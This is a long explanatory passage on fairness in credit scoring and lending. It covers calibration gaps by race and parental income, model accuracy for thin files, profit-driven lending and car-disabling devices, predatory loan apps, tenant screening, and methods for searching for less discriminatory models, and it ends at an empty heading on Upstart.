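The judge held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets credit bureaus report medical debt if they code it to hide the provider and the type of treatment. CDIA's *Federal Court Finds that FCRA Expressly Permits Credit Reports to Include Medical* (2025) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state laws. CDIA is the credit-reporting industry's trade group and was one of the plaintiffs. The practical effect depends on which score a lender uses, because VantageScore 4.0, one of the main commercial scores, no longer counts medical bills.

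None of this proves that a score is unfair to poorer people, because a nearly full credit card may be both a sign of poverty and a good predictor of default. To find out whether the lost points match the risk, researchers have to check how often borrowers went on to default.

### Do people with the same score repay equally often?

If a score exaggerated the risk of lending to poorer people, they would default less often than richer people with the same score. Bakker and colleagues found the opposite. They counted how many people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore of 650 fell at least 90 days behind on a payment over the next four years.

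| People with a score of 650 | Fell at least 90 days behind |
|---|---|
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 43% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 54% |
| Asian | 39% |
| White | 47% |
| Black | 61% |

So the score was not calibrated, but its errors favoured the disadvantaged groups on average. Noise is one possible reason. When a credit file contains little information, the best estimate of the borrower's risk is close to the average for similar people. If the score can't use race or family background, it will move everyone's estimate towards the same average, which makes groups with higher default rates look less risky than they are. In simulations, Blattner and Nelson found that noise alone could produce this pattern if the groups' underlying risks differed.

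The developer of VantageScore had reported in 2022 that its score showed no such racial gaps, but it had estimated race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result, then showed that this method was the main reason the gaps had disappeared. Auditors who have to infer race from addresses should therefore be wary of a finding that there are no racial gaps.

This test has a weakness of its own, because it relies on the same kind of record as the score. If the companies that serve poorer people are more likely to report a missed payment, or less likely to report a punctual one, the recorded gap will differ from the real one. The test also counts an unpaid phone bill as a failure to repay, which may not be what a mortgage lender wants to measure. A lender should repeat the test with defaults on its own loans, although a high interest rate can itself make a default more likely.

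### A generous score can still reject more reliable borrowers

Researchers get a different result if they start with the people who repaid and look back at their scores. In an earlier version of their study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) did this for people who had no serious delinquency in the four years after they were scored. Among them, people with parents in the bottom fifth by income scored 76 points lower than those with parents in the top fifth, and Black people scored 71 points lower than white people.

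An invented example shows how both results can be true. A lender approves everyone with a high score and refuses everyone with a low one.

| | Richer parents | Poorer parents |
|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, default | 40 (5%) | 28 (7%) |
| Low score, refused | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, would default | 80 (40%) | 270 (45%) |
| Refused, would have repaid | 120 | 330 |
| Share of all reliable borrowers refused | 120/880 = 14% | 330/702 = 47% |

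At either score, people with poorer parents default more often than people with richer parents, so the score understates their risk. Yet the lender rejects nearly half of those with poorer parents who would have repaid, compared with one in seven of those with richer parents. This happens because a much larger share of people with poorer parents have low scores, and many people with low scores would have repaid.

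Bakker and colleagues found that some of the real gap remains even among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020. In the middle of that period, those with low-income parents scored about 12 points lower, and Black people scored about 13 points lower than white people. Missed payments can't explain these differences, so they must come from things like balances, use of credit limits and the age of accounts. This is the clearest evidence that some reliable people score lower because they have less money or a shorter history, though 12 points is a small part of the 76-point gap.

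### Scores are less accurate for poorer borrowers

A score can also lead lenders to reject reliable borrowers because it doesn't distinguish them from risky ones. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom would repay, and a lender requires a 95% chance of repayment. In the group with full credit files, the score gives 800 people a 97% chance and 200 people a 62% chance, so the lender turns away only 124 of the 900 reliable borrowers. In the group with thin files, the score gives everyone a 90% chance, and the lender turns away all 900. The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, which are equally likely to repay.

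Blattner and Nelson compared the accuracy of credit scores across groups of US mortgage applicants, using TransUnion credit records for 50 million people. They checked whether each applicant later fell behind on other debts, such as a car loan or credit card, so that they could include applicants whom lenders had rejected. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that the score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. The AUC was 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by estimated income than for the rest, and 7% lower for minority applicants than for others.

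They then tried to reduce the gap in accuracy by training separate models for each group, giving under-represented groups more weight, and using machine learning with 219 variables. None of these changes reduced it much. Differences in the credit files themselves, such as few accounts, a short history or a past default, explained about half of the gap.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval rates. That figure comes from a model of how lenders make decisions, so it is less certain than the measured difference in accuracy. But it suggests that better information about poorer applicants could narrow these gaps considerably without changing how lenders treat risk.

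### Who gains from a better model

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about machine learning. They trained a model on Experian credit files from a panel of a million US households and tested its predictions on data from two years later. The model's AUC averaged about 91%, compared with 85% for a widely used commercial score. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and the model generally ranked these groups as less risky than the commercial score did.

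The commercial score put 41% of people in a risk band that didn't match their actual default rate. In the subprime band, 22% of people defaulted only about as often as people in the band above. This may be partly because the commercial score gives too much weight to factors that count against young and poor people. Length of credit history accounted for 8% of the variation in the new model's rankings, compared with a published 15% for credit scores. New credit and credit mix accounted for 5% each, compared with 10%. The comparison is rough because the published weights come from marketing material.

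Albanesi and Vamossy's model beat the commercial score across everyone with a credit file, while Blattner and Nelson's only matched it among mortgage applicants, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A better model can make better use of a thin file, but it can't use payments that nobody recorded.

A study's findings can also depend on whether it measures who gets a loan or what borrowers pay. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. But they write in their VoxEU summary that machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups when the outcome measured is whether they get a mortgage.

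A more accurate credit score can help a group borrow and still widen the gap between it and another group. Suppose an old model gives 100 people in group A and 100 in group B the same 10% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. A better model puts 90 people from A and 60 from B at 6%, and everyone else at 22%. Sixty people in B can now borrow for the first time, but so can 90 in A. If the lender had instead lent to all 200 under both models and set prices by risk, 40 people in B would now pay more, compared with ten in A.

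The new model in this example can have unequal effects without inferring anyone's race. Fuster and colleagues likewise concluded that the unequal effects they found came mainly from the models' greater flexibility in finding patterns of risk, rather than from inferring which group borrowers belonged to.

### Equal risk, different price

A fair score doesn't guarantee a fair price, because the lender can add its own margin. Mortgages are unusually good for testing this. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy many US mortgages and take on the risk of default in exchange for a set fee from the lender. If a lender sells them two loans in the same risk category, default risk gives it little reason to charge one borrower more than the other.

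In the working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found that lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. An extra 7.9 basis points adds about $158 a year to the interest on a $200,000 loan. They put the total cost at $765 million a year, but revised it to more than $450 million in the published version (2022).

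Software didn't reliably remove the rate gaps. Online "FinTech" lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller ones on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The gaps are small for each borrower. Borrowers can also accept a higher rate in return for lower upfront fees, so auditors should compare total costs as well as rates. Still, this kind of test can detect overcharging that a study of credit scores would miss.

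### Why some people miss more payments

One way to test whether credit scores mostly measure income is to compare the repayment records of people with similar incomes. Those records differ. Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the repayment gaps by race, parental income and hometown. Among people who earned more than $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, the repayment gap between those with richer parents and those with poorer parents was still 13 percentage points. Bakker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which payments of $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquency.

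That range may understate the role of money in the gap between classes. When the researchers added detailed wealth data for about 7,200 people, income and wealth together explained 45% of the gap by parental income, although the figure fell to 33% when they excluded people whose recorded wealth might have been their parents'. Annual tax data also don't show months of low income, so someone who earns $40,000 in steady wages looks identical to someone who earns it in seasonal work.

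Much of the rest seems to start in childhood. The researchers compared people whose families had moved between the same kinds of places at different points in their childhood. Each extra year of childhood in a county where delinquency was one percentage point lower reduced a person's chance of delinquency by about 0.02 points. Moving to a county with a rate ten points lower at birth instead of at age ten would therefore reduce that chance by about two points. Comparisons between siblings gave nearly the same result, so the effect is less likely to come from the kind of family that moves.

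Childhood exposure explains about half of the variation between hometowns, and very little of the effect works through higher adult income. The researchers suspect that children pick up local habits and norms about money, but they call the evidence suggestive. Standard measures of financial literacy could not explain the gaps.

These results are strong evidence that the scoring formula does not create most of the gap. They give less reassurance that the score is fair, because a score that measures risk accurately can still disadvantage people for where they grew up.

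### Language models that assess borrowers

A lender could also give a credit file to a language model and ask whether to approve the loan. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this with 12 invented consumer credit files, each under 40 different names. As in hiring, they found no significant differences by race or gender. The models approved 56% of the applications.

The evidence is strongest for ratings of borrowers, where the researchers could rule out gaps as large as those in the earlier charity study. For rankings, the smallest gap they could reliably detect was 0.13 places, about twice the penalty they were looking for. Twelve files is also a very small sample, and a real lender's instructions and data would be different.

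An auditor could test for a penalty on poverty by keeping an applicant's debts, income and payment record the same and changing one sign of poverty, such as an address in a poor neighbourhood or a prepaid phone. If the model gives the applicant a lower score, the auditor should check past loans to see whether that detail predicts default. If it doesn't, the lower score doesn't reflect risk. Changing only the name doesn't test for a penalty on poverty, because the applicant looks equally poor in every version of the file.

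The lender also needs to know whether the model can predict repayment. It can use the model to estimate the probability of default on several thousand old loans, then compare the estimates with the actual outcomes and with an ordinary scorecard's predictions. A model that treats every name equally but predicts worse than the scorecard will lead the lender to reject more applicants who would have repaid, for the same number of defaults.

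### The case for scoring

Defenders of credit scores can reasonably ask what would replace them. Before lenders relied on scores, loan officers had more discretion. Bakker and colleagues cite a large body of research that finds racial gaps in lending, especially where officers have discretion. A score at least applies the same formula to everyone, and outsiders can test it on millions of cases. The mixed results for FinTech lenders suggest that automation helps with this problem but doesn't solve it.

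The stronger argument, made in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, is that deleting records of default helps the people whose records are deleted but may hurt those who never defaulted, because lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart.

Suppose 900 borrowers have clean records and a 4% risk of default, and 100 have a past default and a 30% risk. A lender that expects to lose all of a $1,000 loan in a default needs about $40 from each person in the first group and $300 from each in the second to cover its losses. If a new law hides past defaults from the lender, it can't tell the groups apart, so it charges everyone $66 to cover the average risk of 6.6%. Each borrower with a past default then pays $234 less, and each of the other 900 pays $26 more. Many of those 900 may also be poor, and some may decide the loan is no longer worth taking.

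Hiding risk can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. A borrower who can't repay a loan may end up with more debt and a worse score, and could lose a car or home. Among the subprime borrowers that Albanesi and Vamossy studied, 44% fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. If a lender approved 1,000 similar people without changing the terms, it should expect hundreds of them to fall seriously behind.

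This argument is a good reason not to delete information that predicts default, but it doesn't justify leaving out information that would help reliable borrowers. Recording on-time rent payments would help lenders judge risk more accurately. It wouldn't necessarily narrow the average gap between groups, because fuller records would also show that some tenants pay late. Bakker and colleagues calculate that the average gap between Black and white people would widen from 100 points to about 130 if scores included everything race predicts about repayment. A lender that adds new data should therefore judge the change by how many more reliable low-income applicants it can approve at the same default rate, because more of them could get loans even if the group's average score fell.

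## What credit systems are optimised for

A lender can use an accurate credit score for something other than avoiding default. If a borrower is likely to miss several payments on a car loan, a lender that wants to minimise defaults would refuse the loan. A lender that wants the most profit might approve it and collect the late fees. A lender that wants more control over the borrower might approve it on condition that it can switch off the car after a missed payment.

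Profit and control overlap as goals, because a lender with more control over borrowers usually makes more money. An investigator still has to separate them, since a cap on late fees would not stop a lender from switching off a borrower's car.

### Why the best customer may be one who pays late

A lender's expected profit on a loan is roughly

expected profit = (1 − *d*) × interest + late fees − *d* × loss − costs

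where *d* is the chance of default and the loss is the money the lender never recovers from a borrower who defaults. The table applies the formula to three invented customers who each borrow $1,000 for a year at the same rate.

| | Pays on time | Often pays late | Often stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Interest if repaid | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Expected late fees | $0 | $90 | $120 |
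| Loss in a default | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Costs | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Expected profit | $46 | $78 | −$36 |

A model that predicts default ranks the punctual customer above the late payer, and a model that predicts profit reverses that order, though both can be accurate. Without the fees, the lender would lose $12 on the late payer and have to refuse the loan or charge more interest.

*Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) found that some real loans that defaulted had earned investors a higher annual return than loans that borrowers repaid. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) describes how a lender can set its approval threshold using expected income and losses, including what it recovers after a default.

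Lenders can charge risky borrowers more without exploiting them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, as investors normally do when repayment is less certain. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. Women therefore paid a little too much for their risk, but the lender does not seem to have overcharged Black borrowers for theirs, and ordinary risk pricing explains most of the pattern in its pricing.

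### A score that predicts collections

Credit Acceptance, a large US company that finances cars for people with poor credit, openly optimises for profit. A dealer sells a car on credit and passes the contract to the company, which pays the dealer part of the contract's value upfront and then collects the borrower's payments. According to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors, a statistical model estimates how much of each contract the company will collect, and the company then pays the dealer "a price designed to maximize economic profit".

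On the average contract from 2025, the borrower owed $25,423 in principal and interest. The company expected to collect 67% of that, about $17,000, and paid the dealer $11,428. The remaining $5,600 or so had to cover its expenses, its cost of capital and any later payments to the dealer. It therefore expected from the start that about a third of the money would never arrive. (That isn't a default rate, because the shortfall includes cancelled contracts.)

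This arrangement can make a loan profitable even if the borrower never repays the full principal. Suppose a borrower owes $15,000 in principal and $10,000 in interest. The company pays the dealer $10,000 and expects to collect $14,000. If it does, it has $4,000 for expenses and profit, even if the borrower loses the car.

State attorneys general alleged that Credit Acceptance, a subprime auto lender, made loans it knew or should have known people could not afford. It sometimes predicted that it would not recover even the principal, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026). Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG* reports that New York's lawsuit alleged the company's projections included late fees, repossession and money taken from borrowers' wages. In one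 alleged case, a mother of two who earned $950 a month got a loan that cost $260 a month.

Credit Acceptance (2023) replied in court that it finances people who otherwise could not buy the cars they need for work. It said that it verifies income, caps payments relative to income, and does not use the score to approve borrowers or set their contract terms. That last point is a good answer to the charge that the score directly raised a borrower's price, but it also means that a very poor score did not, by itself, stop a loan. And a dealer who receives less for a risky contract has a reason to charge more for the car.

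In September 2026 Credit Acceptance agreed to a $710 million settlement with 40 states and Washington, D.C., while denying wrongdoing. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) reports that $634 million of this is debt relief for more than 55,000 borrowers. The company must also cancel 95% of the remaining debt on certain high-risk loans that fail within 12 or 18 months, and it can't sue those borrowers to collect. This changes the profit formula, because an early default now costs the company much more. For some customers, the settlement also caps the car's price at 109% of its retail book value.

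Profit explains this system better than a wish to see borrowers fail. The company earns more from a contract if the borrower pays in full, and it has a strong interest in accurate predictions. It overestimated collections on its 2022 contracts by about eight percentage points, which reduced the expected gap between collections and dealer payments from 20.1% of the amount owed to 11.9%. But it was predicting how much it would collect, and it can still collect money from a borrower who has lost a car.

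### When the price adds to the risk

A $10,000 loan over 48 months costs about $254 a month at 10% interest and $332 at 25%. If a lender charges 25% because it expects a high risk of default, the borrower pays another $78 a month, or about $3,740 over the loan. Some people who could have managed the lower payment will default on the higher one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses bank loans as an example of predictions that change the outcome they are meant to predict.

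An ordinary accuracy test can't detect whether a high interest rate contributed to a default. When a borrower defaults on a loan at 25%, the default appears to confirm the score. To learn what would have happened at 10%, the lender has to assign different rates to similar borrowers at random.

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mexican bank that varied interest rates for 144,000 credit card customers. Cutting the annual rate from 45% to 15% reduced defaults over 26 months by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Central bank regulators had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on defaults among the newest customers, who defaulted most.

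Losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the interest rate over the same period. The researchers think this is because losing a job cost people far more money, since each peso of lost income had about the same effect as each peso of extra card costs.

The required payment may therefore matter more than the rate. Doubling the card's minimum payment raised defaults by 0.8 percentage points during the experiment and lowered them by about a point afterwards, possibly because customers had less debt. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, found a much larger effect on US adjustable-rate mortgages, where halving the monthly payment cut by about 55% the rate at which borrowers fell behind. If car loans responded in proportion, cutting the payment from $332 to $254 would reduce that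 rate by about a quarter. This is a rough guess, since people treat their homes and cars differently.

Some studies of interest rates don't separate the burden of a high rate from differences in who accepts one. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied about 11,000 approved applicants at a Chinese online lender, which offered half of them much cheaper loans. Raising the rate by ten percentage points increased the share of lending written off by about one percentage point, and by more among people with low credit scores. But fewer people accepted the expensive loans, and those who did may have been riskier from the start. Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the two effects at a South African lender, partly by giving some borrowers unexpectedly better terms after they had accepted the original offer. They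 roughly estimated that 13% to 21% of defaults resulted from how borrowers responded to the terms.

The lender may then raise its rate again to cover the extra defaults. Suppose each extra point of interest leads to *k* extra points of default, and each of those forces the lender to add about one more point of interest. An initial increase of *R* points grows to

*R* + *kR* + *k*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *k*)

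With the Chinese lender's *k* of about 0.1, a 15-point increase grows to about 16.7 points. If *k* were 0.5, it would double to 30. The feedback is real, but most of this evidence suggests it is too weak to cause most defaults. The effect should be stronger when a lender sharply raises monthly payments for people with no savings.

### Devices that switch off a car

Some US lenders fit cars with a starter-interruption device, which lets them prevent the engine from starting. USASF Servicing collected loans for a chain of used-car dealerships in the Southeast. Under its written procedure, the device sounded warning tones for four days after a missed payment, and then the company disabled the car, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sues auto loan servicer for UDAAP violations* (2023). The device is designed to make borrowers pay and does nothing to assess whether they can afford a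 loan.

The CFPB also alleged that USASF had mistakenly disabled cars whose owners were not in default. Orrick's *District Court orders auto loan servicing company to pay $42M to CFPB* (2024) reports that in November 2024 a federal court ordered the company to pay more than $42 million for this and other violations, such as wrongful repossessions and overbilling for insurance. The court issued a default judgment, which it can do when a defendant doesn't contest the case, so no trial tested the evidence.

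Lenders argue that a stronger hold over borrowers lets them serve people they would otherwise refuse. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in Uganda, reported in *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) and run with a company that sold solar power systems on credit and could switch them off remotely. The company offered existing customers a loan for school fees. Some loans allowed it to switch off the customer's power after a missed payment, and others did not.

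The threat raised the share of households that fully repaid by 19 percentage points. About two-thirds of the overall improvement in repayment came from changes in borrowers' behaviour, and the rest came from riskier customers turning the loan down. The threat also increased the lender's annual return by 38 percentage points, or 49 in the published version, *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024). Loans without the threat lost a lot of money, so a commercial lender would probably not offer them.

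Borrowers benefited too. Among households offered either kind of loan, school enrolment rose from 88% to 91% of children, and the researchers found no significant harm to household finances. But the median household with a secured loan was locked out, and so went without electricity, for 50 of the first 200 days. Gertler and colleagues also show in a theoretical model that a moderate lockout can be better than a very strict one, because each day without power hurts the household but brings the lender no direct payment.

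The result doesn't transfer easily to cars. A family without solar power has no light for the evening, but a worker without a car may lose their job, and in the Mexican data job loss was far more likely to cause default than a high interest rate was. For cars, there is better evidence on ordinary repossession. Gertler and colleagues cite a study of a Brazilian reform that made it easier to sell repossessed cars. Lenders reduced their margins and lent more money to more people, but a larger share of borrowers defaulted.

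### Phone apps that shame borrowers

Some lending apps in Kenya and India asked for access to a borrower's contacts at installation. If a payment was late, collectors put pressure on the borrower by calling or texting their relatives, friends and employer. Some collectors in India sent contacts doctored nude photos of the borrower.

Contact lists might help a lender predict default, so collecting them doesn't prove that an app was designed for control. Messaging the contacts is much stronger evidence, because by then the lender has already made the loan and the messages can only punish or pressure the borrower.

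Kenya began licensing digital lenders in 2022, under rules that forbid them to use a borrower's phone contacts to chase late payments. In 2023 its data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash, nearly 3 million shillings (about $20,000) over threatening messages and calls. The Reserve Bank of India told lenders in 2022 that their apps must not access borrowers' contact lists, call logs and files. In 2023 Google barred personal loan apps on its Play store from reading contacts and photos.

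Rules for licensed lenders do little about illegal ones. In 2021 a Reserve Bank working group counted about 1,100 lending apps available to Indian Android users and judged around 600 of them illegal. Having the phone block access to contacts works better against illegal apps, at least those installed from an official store.

### Credit data outside lending

A missed loan payment can also affect where someone lives or works. US employers may check an applicant's credit report with written permission, though some states restrict this. Most states let insurers use credit data to price car insurance. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that insurers' credit-based scores predicted claims. Risk pricing is therefore a better explanation than control for insurers' use of credit data, even if it seems unfair to a careful driver who missed a card payment.

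The score for rental applicants that SafeRent sold to landlords is a clearer example of a bad score. Cohen Milstein, the law firm for the plaintiffs who sued SafeRent, says the score ignored housing vouchers, although public authorities pay on average more than 73% of the rent when a tenant has one. On a $1,500 apartment, that would be about $1,095 a month. The tenant's credit history might help to predict whether the landlord will receive the other $405, but a score that ignores the voucher treats the whole rent as equally at risk.

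The lawsuit alleged that SafeRent's score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision, but the judge let the discrimination claims about the score proceed, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In November 2024 the court approved a $2.275 million settlement. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that, for five years, SafeRent must require landlords who request a score to certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher.

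The settlement left open whether the score was unlawful. If the plaintiffs' description is right, missing data explains the problem better than a desire for control or profit. A landlord gains nothing from a score that leaves out guaranteed rent, unless the landlord wants to avoid voucher holders for some other reason.

When landlords and employers use credit records, they strengthen lenders' hold over borrowers. Borrowers who know that a default could mean losing out on an apartment or a job have more reason to pay, even if nobody designed the system for that purpose. But this use of credit records can also make repayment harder, because someone who falls behind after losing a job may have trouble finding another with missed payments on their record.

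### China's social credit system

The social credit system that the Chinese government planned in 2014 is a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local schemes, and much of it concerns businesses. It does not give every citizen a single score, although many people outside China believe it does.

The best-known blacklist belongs to China's Supreme People's Court. It lists people who disobeyed a court judgment, often over an unpaid debt, and bars them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Local governments have also run pilots, such as one in the city of Rongcheng that started residents with 1,000 points, added points for good deeds and deducted them for offences. Foreign reports often confuse the government's system with Sesame Credit, a private score from the payments company Ant. The central bank keeps a separate register of people's loans.

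The court blacklist is openly a tool for controlling people by making them comply, but it isn't a predictive score, because people are listed for something a court has already decided. Rongcheng's points come closer to the popular image, because officials used them to encourage behaviour they approved of. In December 2020 the central government told agencies to base blacklists and penalties on laws or central policy, which limited local officials' ability to invent their own.

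### What to ask a lender for

Investigators should start with the objective function, the quantity that a model maximises or minimises. If it includes only default, the model was not built to find people who pay late fees, though managers may still use its scores to find them. If it includes expected fees or money from repossessions, the lender should have to explain why.

The next results to request are those from experiments comparing two versions of the system. Here is an invented comparison for 1,000 loans.

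| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 60 | 80 |
| Late fees | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Profit | $50,000 | $75,000 |

A lender that adopts the new model has accepted 20 more defaults in exchange for $25,000. That shows it prefers profit to avoiding defaults, but is little evidence about control. An experiment on collection methods would provide better evidence. Suppose text reminders bring 88% of late borrowers up to date, and disabling their cars brings 89%. If the lender keeps disabling cars to gain one percentage point, it is putting very little weight on the harm to borrowers. If reminders work for only 50%, the lender has a much better case for disabling cars, especially if it can show that it would otherwise have refused these people a loan.

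Collection targets also show what a credit system is optimised for. A manager whose bonus depends on how many borrowers get back on schedule has a reason to lower the payments of someone who has been laid off, but if the bonus depends on cash collected this month, the manager has a reason to remotely disable the borrower's car.

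## How to search for a less discriminatory model

A lender or employer that finds an unjustified gap between groups can often narrow it without losing much accuracy, because its current model is seldom the only good one. A less discriminatory alternative is a different model or rule that meets the same business need with a smaller gap. Courts and regulators disagree about when a company has to look for one, but US lenders have been looking for them for years.

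### Why an alternative may exist

Suppose two credit models each misjudge 10% of applicants. If they misjudge different people, they disagree about 20% of applicants even though they are equally accurate. One may wrongly refuse many more women than the other, so the lender can reduce the gap in wrongful refusals between women and men by switching models. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models make different predictions. It arises partly because developers make arbitrary choices, such as which past loans to train on and which random seed to use.

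In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out how useful a model must be before equalising approval rates between groups has to make it less useful. They measure usefulness as the share of reliable borrowers the model approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, giving the second share more weight if defaults are especially costly. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants with default rates of 20% and 40%. A perfect model has a usefulness of 1 and approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other. The way to equalise those rates with the smallest loss of usefulness is to refuse 200 of the 1,400 reliable borrowers, which lowers usefulness to 0.86. An ordinary model that approves 92.5% of reliable borrowers and 30% of defaulters has a usefulness of about 0.63. Some other set of decisions would therefore be at least as useful and approve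 both groups at the same rate.

This is a good answer to a lender who says the gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the lender can't use it to find those decisions, because calculating them requires knowing in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory set of decisions is computationally intractable in general, though a company with full information could efficiently get very close.

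### The search procedure

The company should decide how to measure a model's business performance, and how much performance it is willing to lose, before it sees any candidate models. Otherwise it can usually find some measure on which an alternative it doesn't want does worse. Some lenders tolerate the same drop in accuracy that they would accept before rebuilding a model, such as 5%. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that practice varies widely. Some lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

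There are several ways to generate candidates:

| Change | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or replace a variable | Leave out the age of the oldest account | Other variables may carry the same information |
| Change the target | Predict default on this loan, not on any bill | There may be fewer past cases to learn from |
| Reweight the data | Count each borrower with a thin file three times | It adds no new facts about those borrowers |
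| Penalise the gap | Minimise error + *λ* × gap, where a larger *λ* puts more weight on fairness | Training uses data on race or sex |
| Move the threshold | Approve applicants with up to an 8% risk instead of 6% | More borrowers default |

In this invented example, a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $500 on each default. It tests its current model and three candidate replacements on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and will accept 2% less profit.

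| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Defaults | Profit | Selection-rate ratio | Ratio on newer applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 800 | 640 | 50 | $114,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1. Two variables dropped | 790 | 672 | 56 | $112,600 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2. Large fairness penalty | 760 | 730 | 70 | $107,000 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 3. Hundreds of variables added | 796 | 691 | 57 | $114,500 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

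The lender should plot each model's profit against its ratio. Candidate 3 beats both the current model and candidate 1 on both measures in the original data, but most of its improvement disappears on newer applicants because it fitted chance patterns in that data. Candidate 2 nearly closes the gap but costs 6% of profit. If candidate 1's profit also holds up, the lender should choose it. The lender would have missed candidate 1 if it had taken only candidate 3 to the final test.

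The example assumes that the lender knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A real lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants just below its threshold. It should also check accuracy within each group. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) warn that narrowing the gap in outcomes can make decisions less accurate for the most vulnerable borrowers, for example if a lender approves more of them without getting better at telling who can repay. Their simulation suggests that lenders can balance the two aims.

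*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule, which addresses critics' objection that a company could search forever. If retraining costs $500 and a lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at $50,000, the lender should stop when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected reduction. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent.

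This rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. A new variable or target could still make a big difference, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different families of model. The company should record what it tried, the results and why it chose its final model.

### Do the gains last?

Laufer and colleagues show why better results on past data are little proof that an alternative model would work. A rule could approve exactly those people in an old dataset who repaid, and everyone in a newer one. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. They argue that courts should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and be more sceptical if it is much more complex than the original.

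Researchers tested a simple search by training 10,000 versions of each of several models. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On a dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, this narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree and by about one point for a random forest, which combines many trees. The random forest also became slightly more useful. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people and a small initial gap, the search made no significant difference.

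The search often missed the version that later turned out to be fairest. With the random forest on the income data, it picked the best of the 100 in only 30% to 37% of trials, depending on how the researchers generated the versions. A company's records will therefore often show that it rejected a model that would have been fairer, but this isn't evidence of bad faith.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) searched more systematically in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Their software searches all linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant, for the one with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful refusals. The model must not wrongly refuse or wrongly approve applicants more often than the current one does. If the search finishes, it can also show that no better linear model exists for those data, although another kind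 of model might be better.

Each of 18 audits on three public datasets found a less discriminatory model. In 15 of them, that model still had a smaller gap between groups on new data. In one audit, the gap in wrongful refusals between people with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 10.2% to 2.3%.

But the published test results show that only two of the 18 alternatives matched the original model on both kinds of error. Thirteen of the other 16 wrongly rejected fewer people but wrongly accepted more. In one of the German credit audits, the alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original. A lender would not consider those models equivalent. The study is strong evidence that fairer models are easy to find, but much weaker evidence that they cost the lender nothing.

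### The dispute over Upstart

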